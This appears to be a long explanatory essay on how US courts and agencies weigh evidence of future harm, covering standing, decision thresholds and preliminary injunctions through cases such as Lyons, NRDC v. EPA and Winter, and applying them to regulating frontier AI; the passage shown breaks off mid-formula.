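# How courts and agencies weigh speculative evidence of future harm, and what AI risk policy can learn

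## What has to be decided when a harm has not happened yet?

Courts and government agencies often have to rule on harms that have not happened yet, such as an assault that may recur, a market that may shrink, or a chemical that may turn out to be toxic. Evidence of such a harm is speculative because nobody can yet observe the harm itself. If a judge or official waits for certainty, the harm may happen first, but acting on every warning will stop many harmless activities. The law uses separate tests for different kinds of decision rather than a general rule for choosing between these mistakes, and the tests require very different amounts of proof.

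Adolph Lyons sued over both a past injury and a possible future one. In October 1976, Los Angeles police officers pulled him over for a burned-out taillight and choked him until he blacked out, injuring his larynx. By his account, he had not resisted. He sought damages and an order forbidding the city's police to use chokeholds unless someone appeared to threaten them with deadly force. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to throw out the request for the order but left the damages claim standing. The majority reasoned that the first choking did nothing to establish "a real and immediate threat" that officers would stop Lyons and choke him again without provocation.

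Justice Thurgood Marshall answered in dissent that at least 16 people had died after Los Angeles police chokeholds since 1975. He argued that because nobody could ever prove they would be the next victim, the city could keep its policy for as long as it was willing to pay for the injuries and deaths. The two sides were considering different probabilities. The majority accepted that officers somewhere in the city might well use the hold illegally, but called it speculation that they would use it on Lyons himself. A harm can be nearly certain for a population and improbable for each of its members, so the outcome of a case can depend on which of those probabilities the legal test uses.

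### Four choices in every test

Any legal test for future harm settles four matters, whether or not the judge separates them.

- Somebody bears the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence and to persuade. The side that bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Lyons bore it.
- The harm has to reach some level of probability. For Lyons the threat had to be "real and immediate", a phrase to which the justices attached no number.
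- Some material counts as evidence and some does not. The justices treated the first choking as relevant to the risk of a second, but insufficient alone, and they gave no weight to how frightened Lyons was.
- Something follows when a party meets the test. It may be a hearing, a study, a pause or a ban. Lyons wanted a ban on a police practice across a whole city, and the majority said that federal courts should be slow to grant such orders against local police.

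The burden of proof matters most when the evidence cannot settle the question. Radford, in *Statistical Error and Legal Error*, quotes Justice Sandra Day O'Connor on libel suits in which nobody can establish whether a statement was true: "it is in those cases that the burden of proof is dispositive." Evidence often cannot settle disputes about the future either. The traditional reason for placing the burden on the person who sues is that he wants to change the status quo, but when an activity is new, it is often unclear what the status quo is. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, observes that the legal default varies, since people may not drive until the state licenses them but may go about their lives until a court commits them to an institution.

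### Standards of proof and standards of review

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Most American civil cases use a preponderance of the evidence, which means the claim must be more than 50% likely to be true. Some claims need clear and convincing evidence, which, according to Kaplow, some people loosely equate with 75%. A criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) puts the criminal standard above 99%. The paper also gives figures of 90%, 95% and 99.8% for the "full conviction of the judge" that civil courts in continental Europe require. These numbers are scholars' interpretations, and judges and juries seldom use them.

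When a harm has not happened yet, the fact to be proved may itself be a probability. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if the chance of an accident times its cost exceeds the cost of preventing it. In *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, Talbot Page (1983) gives the example of a $1,000 precaution against a $5,000 injury. The injured person has to show that the chance of an accident was above 20% and, on one reading, has to show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely than not to be true. A court that requires the harm itself to be more likely than not sets a much higher bar, because the chance of an accident then has to be above 50%.

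A standard of review determines how closely a court checks a decision that someone else has already made. American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and a discretionary order such as an injunction only for abuse of discretion. When courts review a federal agency's decision, they usually ask whether it was "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In practice, the agency must have considered the relevant factors and given reasons that fit the evidence formally before it, but it does not have to convince the court that its forecast is right. Two agencies could therefore draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence of a future harm, and courts could uphold both.

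### Expert testimony

Most evidence about the future comes from experts, and in a federal trial the judge decides whether the jury hears them. Some federal courts used to apply the Frye test, which required a method to be generally accepted, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Supreme Court's Trilogy on Admissibility of Expert Testimony*. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to act as gatekeepers and to consider whether a theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether other scientists accept it. Later decisions extended this gatekeeping to every kind of expert and let judges exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

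*Rule 702* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2023) now governs expert testimony. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The drafting committee added this wording because many courts had been admitting testimony with weak foundations and leaving juries to weigh the weaknesses.

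The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the expert's method, not to the conclusion or the harm. An expert may testify to a 2% risk if a sound method produced the figure. According to the committee's notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, excluding expert testimony is the exception, and no single factor for judging reliability is decisive. One of those factors, the error rate, is still a problem for anyone forecasting something unprecedented, because there is no record of past forecasts to check. Laboratory tests of AI models and surveys of expert opinion would both face this problem. The rule binds federal courts, but agencies and legislatures may rely on evidence that a trial judge would exclude.

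### The threshold probability

A simple calculation gives a benchmark for how probable a harm should be before someone acts on it. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Acting against a danger that is not real is a false alarm, with loss *C*. Failing to act against a real danger is a missed harm, with loss *H*. Each loss measures how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the right decision, so right decisions have zero loss.

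| | Danger is real (*p*) | Danger is not real (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | *C* |
| Do not act | *H* | 0 |

Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Acting is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *H*) > *C*, and so the rule is to act when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold probability is 50%, which is the preponderance standard. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The threshold rises above 50% when a false alarm is the worse mistake. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply legal scholar John Kaplan's version to criminal trials, where anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should want a probability of guilt above 90% to convict. Judges use a related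 formula when deciding whether to halt an activity while a case is pending.

Page gives the example of a drug that relieves nausea in pregnancy but may cause birth defects. The relief is worth $300 million, and the defects, if the drug does cause them, cost $1 billion. Withdrawing a safe drug wastes $300 million. Leaving a harmful one on sale costs a net $700 million, because the women who take it still get the relief. Withdrawal is therefore the better choice when the probability of harm is above 300/(300 + 700), or 30%. A court that put the probability at 45% and applied the ordinary civil standard of more than 50% would side with the manufacturer, and similar drugs would stay on sale, each with an expected net loss to society of $150 million.

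A low threshold produces many false alarms even when it is set correctly. Page imagines 1,000 such cases: 300 in which the evidence supports a 10% probability of harm, 500 at 40% and 200 at 80%. A regulator that acts when the probability is above 30% will have 340 false alarms and miss 30 harms. One that acts only above 50% will have 40 false alarms and miss 230 harms, which is 100 fewer mistakes. But at the costs Page assigns to each kind of error, the mistakes cost $123 billion under the lower threshold and $173 billion under the higher one. The number of errors is therefore a poor way to judge a regulator unless one also considers what each error cost.

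Kaplow would confine this reasoning to decisions about future conduct, such as licences, merger approvals and injunctions. Punishing past acts matters mainly because people anticipate it, so the right standard there depends on how many harmful acts it deters and how many innocent ones it discourages. Page's example is a lawsuit over a past injury, and his formula applies only because he treats the verdict as a signal to the makers of similar drugs. For decisions about whether to permit something, Kaplow finds the preponderance rule deficient because it leaves out harm and benefit. An examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous substances than before licensing an ordinary driver. He also insists that *p* reflect how common harmful cases are among those that come up for decision, just as a doctor reading a test result considers how common the disease is.

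### Waiting and monitoring

Besides acting or not acting, a decision-maker can often wait and collect more evidence. Medicine has a worked-out theory of this choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, replaced the single threshold with two. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between.

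The positions of the two depend on how good the test is. Call the share of real dangers that it detects *Se* (its sensitivity) and the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears *Sp* (its specificity). In the notation used here, the formulas that de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, set out for tuberculosis become:

- lower threshold: (1 − *Sp*)*C* / [(1 − *Sp*)*C* + *Se* × *H*]
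- upper threshold: *Sp* × *C* / [*Sp* × *C* + (1 − *Se*)*H*]

If *H* is again 99 times *C*, and a monitoring scheme catches 80% of real dangers and clears 90% of harmless cases, then monitoring is the best course for any probability of danger between about 0.13% and 4.3%. At 1%, acting and not acting each have an expected loss of 0.99*C*. Monitoring first, and acting only if the result indicates danger, reduces this to about 0.30*C*.

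These figures assume that monitoring is free and that no harm occurs in the meantime. If monitoring costs *W*, including any damage done during the wait, then at 1% it is the best choice only while *W* is below roughly 0.69*C*. In general, monitoring beats both alternatives when its result could change the decision, the result will arrive before the harm does, and the expected saving from fewer mistakes exceeds *W*. De Rooij and colleagues make the same exception for tests that are expensive or themselves harmful.

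Kaivanto applies this to AI regulation using a model from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise. A red light is right when the loss from false alarms is small compared with the loss from missed harms, each weighted by its probability. A green light is right when it is large, and an amber "wait-and-monitor" policy is right in between. The amber range narrows as the science gets worse at telling harmful products from harmless ones. If the evidence is no better than a coin toss, the range disappears, and the decision depends entirely on those losses and on prior beliefs. Kaivanto thinks this helps explain polarisation, because people who do not trust the science have no reason to wait for more of it.

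Doctors do not seem to use the calculated thresholds in practice. The studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed found that tuberculosis treatment becomes worthwhile when the probability of disease reaches around 2% to 3%, yet most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is that doctors appear to regret a death from needless treatment more than a death from untreated disease. In a small Rwandan study, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% that the doctors gave by intuition. These findings may not apply to judges, and the formula may omit things that doctors rightly care about, but the gap is a reason to be suspicious of a demand for proof that nobody has checked against the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act.

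### Where the formula breaks down

The calculation needs a value for *p*, but there may be no agreed value. Page shows that a court unsure of the probability should use the average of the values it thinks possible, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 10%. The average is about 2%, double the 1% threshold that applies when *H* is 99 times *C*, so the court should act. But a court that applied the preponderance test to whether the risk exceeds the threshold would refuse, because the risk is probably below it. This error becomes more likely as the possible harm grows relative to the cost of preventing it. If the evidence doesn't support even a rough range, the court can't use the formula to decide whether to act, but can still use it to work out how small a probability would justify acting.

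The threshold also fails when the harm has no limit. As *H* grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and if *H* is infinite, any possibility of harm, however remote, is enough to justify a ban. By the same logic, someone who regards the lost benefits as infinite can oppose any ban. Kaivanto therefore requires both the harm and the lost benefits to be finite. He traces the strongest forms of the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protection, to values that people refuse to trade against anything else. He finds the same refusal in the strongest pro-innovation principles. Even a finite *H* can make the threshold hard to apply. If *H* is a million times *C*, the threshold is about one in a million, and hardly anyone can tell a risk of that size from one ten times smaller.

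Irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution when knowledge is improving, because a society that holds back today can still go ahead later. But precautions can be irreversible too. A research group that disbands under a ban may never reassemble, and that loss counts toward *C*. Precautions also create new risks. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer, Kaivanto notes, some of the substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and they may have added to global warming. If acting creates a new hazard that does harm *R* whether or not the original danger was real, the threshold for acting rises to (*C* + *R*)/(*C* + *H*).

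Every part of this calculation is harder for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People fear harms ranging from lost jobs to human extinction and hope for very large benefits, and there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate *p*. Waiting is also harder. Kaivanto argues that small supervised trials can keep the stakes low enough to learn from particular applications of a general-purpose model, but not from the model itself.

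## How likely must an injury be before a court will hear the case?

Lyons lost his request for an order against the police at the first step, because the justices decided that he lacked standing. Standing requires a person suing in a US federal court to have suffered, or be sufficiently likely to suffer, an injury of their own. The requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits federal judges to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". The injury must be concrete and, if it hasn't happened yet, imminent. The person suing must also show that the defendant's conduct is the cause (causation) and that a ruling in their favour would probably prevent or repair the injury (redress). They bear the burden of proof on all these points. Plausible allegations are enough at the start of a case, but later they need evidence.

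Even a tiny injury can be enough for a court to hear a case. *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* (Bradley and Young, 2024) quotes an appeals court that accepted an "identifiable trifle". Someone who has certainly lost a dollar can therefore sue, while a court may turn away someone who has a small chance of dying.

### "Certainly impending" and "substantial risk"

The Supreme Court has used two phrases for how likely a future injury must be. It applied the stricter one, "certainly impending", in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, media organisations and human rights groups had challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to people the government might well be watching, and they said they now had to travel to hold some conversations in person. The justices ruled, by five votes to four, that the threatened injury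 was not certainly impending.

Bradley and Young point out that the plaintiffs did not know whom the government was watching, whether it would use this law or a different one, whether the special court that supervises such surveillance would approve, or whether the interception would work. If four such steps were independent and each 80% likely, the chance that all four would happen would be only 41%. The majority also refused to count the cost of the travel as an injury, because otherwise anyone could obtain standing by spending money to avoid a harm they feared.

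In a footnote in *Clapper*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that some earlier cases had required only a "substantial risk" of harm. A year later, it stated in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014) that either a "certainly impending" injury or a "substantial risk" of one would suffice. In that case an anti-abortion group feared prosecution under an Ohio law against false campaign statements, and every justice agreed that it could sue. Read literally, a "certainly impending" harm has a probability close to 100%, whereas a "substantial risk" might be 30% or 3%. Many lower courts nevertheless kept applying the stricter standard.

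Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the answer depends on whether the plaintiff wants damages or an injunction. A credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, and those people could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, even though Congress had given them a right to sue, because no business had yet seen the false entries in their files. The majority compared them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, having faced a risk but suffered no harm she could claim for. A plaintiff who wants an injunction, however, can rely on a risk of future harm if it is "sufficiently imminent and substantial".

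### One estimate, two results

None of these phrases sets a numerical threshold, so the outcome depends heavily on how the parties and the judges describe the risk. The clearest example is the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), in which the same three appeals judges ruled both ways within six months on whether the court could hear the case.

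The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A treaty banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for critical uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule setting out the American exceptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with about 490,000 members, argued that the rule allowed too much new production. The group's expert predicted that this production would cause more than 10 deaths, more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and more than 700 cataracts.

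In March 2006, the judges took the 10 deaths and spread them over 293 million Americans and the 145 years that the expert's model covered:

10 / (293,000,000 × 145) ≈ 1 in 4.2 billion per person per year.

The judges also quoted the pesticide industry's expert, who estimated that even if NRDC's members were immortal, about 12,000 years would pass before the rule killed one of them. The judges had doubts about NRDC's own estimate, which assumed that EPA would keep granting exemptions until 2018 and might have included cases in other countries. But they held that the risk was trivial even if that estimate was right, and dismissed the case.

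In August, the D.C. Circuit withdrew that opinion. EPA's expert, who had built the model both sides were using, had since told the judges that yearly figures were impractical and lifetime risk was a better measure. A person's lifetime chance of getting a nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule was 1 in 200,000 by the industry's calculation and 1 in 129,000 by EPA's. Among NRDC's nearly half a million members, that meant two to four cancers, and the judges found that the group had standing.

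Besides changing the period, the judges had switched the harm from deaths to nonfatal cancers, which NRDC's expert predicted would be 200 times as numerous. The table shows the effect of each change separately. Like the first opinion, it uses the expert's original estimates and assumes a constant US population.

| Harm | One person, one year | One person, all 145 years | Expected cases among 490,000 members, all 145 years |
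|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 in 4.2 billion | 1 in 29 million | 0.02 |
| Nonfatal skin cancer | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 147,000 | 3.3 |

Using the longer period made the risk 145 times larger, and counting cancers instead of deaths made it another 200 times larger. If the judges had counted deaths over all 145 years, they would have expected 0.02 deaths among the members, and NRDC might still have lost. If they had kept the yearly rate but counted cancers, they would have expected the first member to fall ill after about 43 years. The first opinion mentioned the cancers in a footnote, but it gave the yearly risk of 1 in 21 million as if it were the risk over the whole 145 years.

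It also mattered whether the judges considered the risk to one member or to the whole group. Each member was very unlikely to get cancer because of the rule. But if cases occur independently, the chance that at least one of 490,000 members would get it was about 91% using the industry's figure and 98% using EPA's. For a group of 10,000 members facing the same individual risk, the chance would have been only 5% to 7%.

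NRDC got its hearing but lost the case because it relied on decisions by the treaty's member countries that American courts could not enforce. The judges declined to say whether courts should use a numerical test at all, a question on which appeals courts disagreed. Some had suggested that any increase in the risk of serious harm is an injury. In its first NRDC opinion, the court had rejected that view because doubling a risk of 1 in 100 billion still leaves a trivial risk.

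### Adding up small risks

The D.C. Circuit then took a stricter approach in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007). After a series of fatal tyre blowouts, Congress had ordered a regulation requiring new cars to warn drivers about underinflated tyres. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, thought the resulting rule was too weak, partly because the warning light could take 20 minutes to come on. It claimed that a stronger rule would prevent injuries to several hundred people a year.

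Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase included. He refused to treat exposure to a risk as an injury in itself, arguing that risk is abstract, that it falls on everyone alike, and that counting it would erase the difference between imminent harms and merely possible ones. He also found that Public Citizen could not combine 130,000 remote claims into one strong claim. Under the group's theory, almost any citizen could challenge almost any rule, because most regulation slightly raises somebody's risk or lowers it by less than they would like.

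This is hard to reconcile with the NRDC decision. If "several hundred" means 300 injuries a year among 300 million Americans, each person's risk is one in a million per year, or about 1 in 20,000 over 50 years on the road. That is six to ten times the cancer risk that was enough for the court to hear NRDC's case. However, the evidence was weaker because Public Citizen's estimate was not in the record and no expert had explained it. The majority wrote that they would have dismissed the claim under Supreme Court precedent alone, but because of the NRDC decision they let the group submit more evidence. They dismissed the case in 2008.

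Other judges have been willing to add up small risks. In 2008, a different appeals court let a civil rights group challenge a Florida voter registration law that allegedly led officials to reject 2% of minority applicants. About 200 of the group's members were subject to the law, so there was a 98% chance that officials would reject at least one of them.

The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). Environmental groups were challenging rules that let the US Forest Service approve small timber sales without the usual public comments and appeals. At first they had standing because one member planned to return to a site that the Service wanted to log, but the parties settled the dispute over that site. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the groups had hundreds of thousands of members who used forests across the country, so the rules were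 virtually certain to affect some of them. The majority required the groups to identify a specific member whom a particular project threatened.

Bradley and Young observe that the NRDC judges had accepted an argument much like Breyer's. The two cases differ in that every NRDC member lived under the same ozone layer, whereas most members of the groups in *Summers* would never go near an affected site. Still, no NRDC member could say that they would be among those who got cancer, and it is doubtful whether NRDC would get its hearing today.

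*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the main precedent for hearing cases about very widely shared risks. Massachusetts and others challenged EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the state could sue, and the ruling led to the agency's 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health. Massachusetts had an injury of its own because it was losing coastal land it owned to rising seas, and the majority wrote that an injury still counts when many people suffer it. Cutting emissions from American cars would slow global warming only slightly, but the majority held that this was enough redress. They also said that states deserve "special solicitude". Kavanaugh pointed to those words in the tyre case, where no state was suing.

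### Avoiding the forecast

In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (January 2026), the Supreme Court majority avoided the problem by choosing an injury that nobody has to predict. Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if voters sent them in time. Congressman Michael Bost argued that federal law forbids this. He had won his last election with 75% of the vote, and an appeals court had dismissed his fear of defeat as hypothetical.

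Seven justices held that Bost could sue. Five of them, led by Chief Justice John Roberts, reasoned that a candidate has a personal stake in the rules for counting votes, whether or not those rules affect the result. If the organisers of a 100-metre race unexpectedly extended it to 105 metres, every runner would lose the chance to compete in the race they had entered, even those who would have finished in the same place.

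Roberts gave reasons for not requiring candidates to show a substantial risk of defeat. Candidates often could not produce that evidence until shortly before election day or after it, when a court's intervention does the most damage. Judges would have to become "political prognosticators", and even professional forecasters have made embarrassing mistakes about elections. A candidate would also have to reveal in public which voters he expected to lose.

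Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but objected to a special rule for candidates. In her view, Bost had an ordinary financial injury because his campaign paid people to watch the count of late ballots. She relied on *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which farmers had standing because they were paying to keep genetically modified alfalfa from contaminating their crops. Money reasonably spent to avoid a substantial risk counts as an injury. The majority replied that on this view a candidate who paid his observers a penny could sue, while one who used volunteers could not.

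Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have dismissed the case because every voter shares the interest in a fair election. She wrote that "substantial risk" had been the standard for decades and was not especially demanding. Judges could apply it to elections using polls, past results and expert testimony. In a 2019 census case, several states obtained standing partly by showing that they would lose federal money if officials undercounted households with noncitizens by as little as 2%. She added that Lyons might have won under the majority's approach by claiming a stake in the rules that governed his encounters with the police.

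Jackson is more convincing on whether judges can handle forecasts, because they do so in many other cases. Roberts's point about timing is stronger. A test is badly designed if the evidence needed to pass it tends to come too late to be useful, and this could happen with many harms besides a lost election. But the majority limited its ruling to candidates and vote-counting rules, so people who fear other kinds of harm still have to show a sufficient risk.

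### Who should decide whether a risk is big enough?

Bradley and Young think judges should ask who should decide whether a given probability of injury suffices, instead of looking for the right probability themselves. Article III specifies no probability, and judges are poorly equipped to estimate the odds. Bradley and Young would usually leave the decision to whoever makes the underlying law, which may be a legislature, an agency or the courts that develop the common law. For example, Congress could provide in an environmental statute that exposure to a certain risk counts as an injury. Judges could still turn away premature disputes under the separate doctrine of ripeness, or refuse an injunction when the danger is remote.

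They are sceptical of rival proposals that keep a threshold. The scholar Jonathan Nash would let people sue whenever the probability of a harm multiplied by its size is above zero, but he would exclude trivial risks, which brings back the problem of where to draw the line. Bradford Mank would let people sue over a lifetime risk of death or serious injury of at least one in a million. NRDC's members would probably meet that threshold for skin cancer but not for deaths.

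Leiter (2009), who had worked on NRDC's brief, also argues in *Substance or Illusion* that legislators should decide whether a tiny risk is an injury and that agencies should measure the risk. She points out that the D.C. Circuit demands a "substantial" risk even when the agency's own experts have calculated it, so the test does more than screen out bad science. It also forces citizens' groups to pay for expensive statistical evidence before a judge will consider whether the agency broke the law.

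Asking who should decide how much risk is enough works well only when someone has already decided. In the NRDC case, the Clean Air Act allowed people to challenge EPA's rules but set no minimum risk that a challenger had to face, so the judges had to choose one. In *TransUnion*, Congress had decided, but the Supreme Court overrode its choice for 6,332 people. Bradley and Young respond that the ruling has little bearing on injunctions and leaves Congress considerable freedom. Their reading is reasonable, but they acknowledge that some lower courts interpret the ruling more broadly.

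Bradley and Young defend the result in *Summers* even though they accept that some member was almost certain to be injured. They argue that judges need a real person and a real project in front of them to see how a policy works in practice. This may be a good reason, but it would exclude some plaintiffs however likely their injury was.

The threshold formula supports requiring only a low probability of injury at this stage. Hearing a case that turns out to be groundless does much less harm than banning something harmless, while turning away a case about a real harm may leave an unlawful danger in place. The probability required for a hearing should therefore be well below the one that justifies an injunction. Kavanaugh would object that this overlooks a serious problem, because judges would end up supervising decisions that belong to elected officials.

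### Who could sue over a catastrophic AI risk?

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that some experts think could lead to human extinction, and a citizen sues to stop the release. In one respect, this citizen would have a stronger claim than NRDC. A pesticide harms a few unknown members of a population, so each person's risk is tiny. But if an event would kill everyone, each person's risk is as high as the risk of the event. A 1% chance of extinction would expose every citizen to more than 1,000 times the risk that was enough for NRDC. That risk would also be personal in the legal sense, since even Kavanaugh accepted that a harm can strike many people and still injure each of them individually. Suing as a group would not help, because the chance that at least one member dies would still be 1%.

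The citizen would have much more trouble proving the 1%. NRDC could use a model built by EPA's expert, which both sides relied on. No comparable model exists for an AI catastrophe, and without one a judge could easily call the figure conjecture. The citizen would also have to show how much of the danger came from this particular release. If all AI development together carried a 1% risk and the release added a hundredth of that, the increase would be 1 in 10,000. That still exceeds NRDC's figure, but it would be even harder to prove. The catastrophe might also depend on the choices of users, criminals and rival developers, and a judge might find too many uncertain steps, as in *Clapper*. An order against one company would leave the others free to continue, although *Massachusetts v. EPA* suggests that a partial reduction in risk can be enough for standing. People who sued to stop a particle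 collider faced similar obstacles. Even with standing, the citizen would need to identify a law that the company had broken.

Some other plaintiffs would have a better chance, though mostly with narrower claims:

- A state could ask for the "special solicitude" that Massachusetts received, but it would need an injury of its own, such as a threat to computer systems that it runs.
- A hospital that pays for extra protection against AI-assisted hacking could claim the expense, as the alfalfa farmers did, if the risk of an attack was substantial. The case would then be about hacking and not about extinction.
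- Someone whom an AI system had already injured could seek damages. To obtain an order about the future, they would have to show, as Lyons could not, that it was likely to happen to them again.
- Congress could give people a right to sue over specified AI dangers. After *TransUnion*, such a right would be safer for injunctions than for damages. State courts could go further under state law, because Article III does not bind them.

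The developer would get into court much more easily. If an agency ordered it to delay a model, it would start losing money immediately, and the Supreme Court has said there is ordinarily little question that a party the government directly regulates has standing. Leiter notes that scholars have long criticised standing law for favouring regulated businesses over the people whom regulation protects. With frontier AI, judges could therefore readily correct an agency's false alarms but might never hear a challenge to its failure to act.

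Courts are least likely to hear cases about risks that are widely shared and hard to quantify. Legislatures and agencies can still act on these risks, since neither needs standing. Kavanaugh suggested that if the tyre rule proved too weak, people could sue carmakers after an accident. Suing afterwards offers some remedy for a car crash, but an AI catastrophe on the scale some people fear might leave nobody able to sue.

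## When will a judge halt an activity before harm is proved?

Someone who needs to prevent a harm rather than sue afterwards can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops or compels conduct while a case is undecided. The trial may be years away, and the judge has to predict both who will win and what will happen in the meantime, usually from only written statements and a short hearing.

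### Whales and submarines

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy had scheduled 14 training exercises off southern California, ending in January 2009, in which crews would use sonar to hunt for submarines. NRDC, the environmental group from the methyl bromide case, argued that the noise harmed whales and drove them ashore. It sued on the ground that the Navy had not written an environmental impact statement, which U.S. agencies must write before a major action likely to affect the environment significantly.

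A trial judge let the exercises go ahead under restrictions, and the Navy challenged two of the restrictions. One required crews to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, compared with 200 yards under the Navy's own rules. The other required them to reduce the sonar's power in sea conditions that carry sound unusually far.

The justices lifted both restrictions. Under the test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out, a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show four things:

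1. They are likely to win the case.
2. Without the injunction, they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not make good.
3. The balance of hardships is in their favour.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The lower courts had held that a plaintiff with a strong legal claim needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "too lenient". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that a preliminary injunction is an extraordinary remedy, which a judge may grant only on a clear showing that the plaintiff is entitled to it. He cited *Lyons*, the chokehold case, among the precedents. A test that requires only a possibility would also screen out hardly any plaintiffs, because almost any activity might cause irreparable harm.

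The Navy won, however, because the majority thought its need for realistic training plainly outweighed harm to "an unknown number" of animals, not because of the stricter wording. The trial judge had found irreparable harm to a "near certainty", and the majority assumed that NRDC had shown it. The danger that badly trained crews would miss an enemy submarine was also a forecast, but the majority accepted it largely on the word of senior officers. Roberts added that even if NRDC won at trial, the natural remedy would be to make the Navy write the report, which would not require it to stop training.

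Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice David Souter, dissented. She and the majority cited very different figures from the same Navy assessment. Roberts mentioned eight physical injuries to dolphins a year, which lookouts could probably prevent. Ginsburg counted 564 physical injuries and about 170,000 disturbances of behaviour. The injuries included 436 to Cuvier's beaked whales, of which perhaps only 1,121 lived off California, Oregon and Washington. She also defended the "sliding scale", under which a judge may accept a lower probability of harm when the plaintiff is very likely to win. She wrote that the Supreme Court had never rejected that approach and that she did not believe it was doing so now.

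### What is left of the sliding scale

Lower courts have mostly read *Winter* more strictly than Ginsburg did, requiring that irreparable harm be likely no matter how strong the legal claim is. But federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff who faces much greater hardship than the defendant can get an injunction on a weaker legal claim.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still uses a sliding scale. A plaintiff there can get a preliminary injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits if the hardships tip sharply in their favour and irreparable harm is likely. The Second Circuit in New York and the Seventh in Chicago also kept a sliding scale, but the Fourth and Tenth Circuits concluded that the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter* had ended it. The Third Circuit requires irreparable harm to be more likely than not, but the plaintiff's chance of winning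 need only be "significantly better than negligible".

*Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024) concerned injunctions requested by a government agency. Starbucks had fired several workers who were trying to form a union at a café in Memphis. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law, asked a court to order Starbucks to reinstate them while it heard their case. Under the test then used in that region, the agency needed only "reasonable cause" to believe that the company had broken the law, and any substantial, non-frivolous legal theory was enough.

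The Supreme Court rejected this shortcut. Unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, a judge must apply the same four-part test to an agency as to anyone else, without deferring to the agency's provisional view of the facts or the law. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but objected that Congress had wanted judges to interfere less in labour disputes. If a future AI regulator can issue its own orders, courts may review them deferentially, but if it has to ask a federal judge to stop a developer, it will get no deference unless its statute provides for it.

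### A formula for injunctions

In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit expressed the decision as an inequality. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its contract with a distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to keep supplying the distributor until the case was over. Posner wrote that a judge should grant a preliminary injunction if

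*P* × *Hp* > (1 − *P*) × *Hd*.

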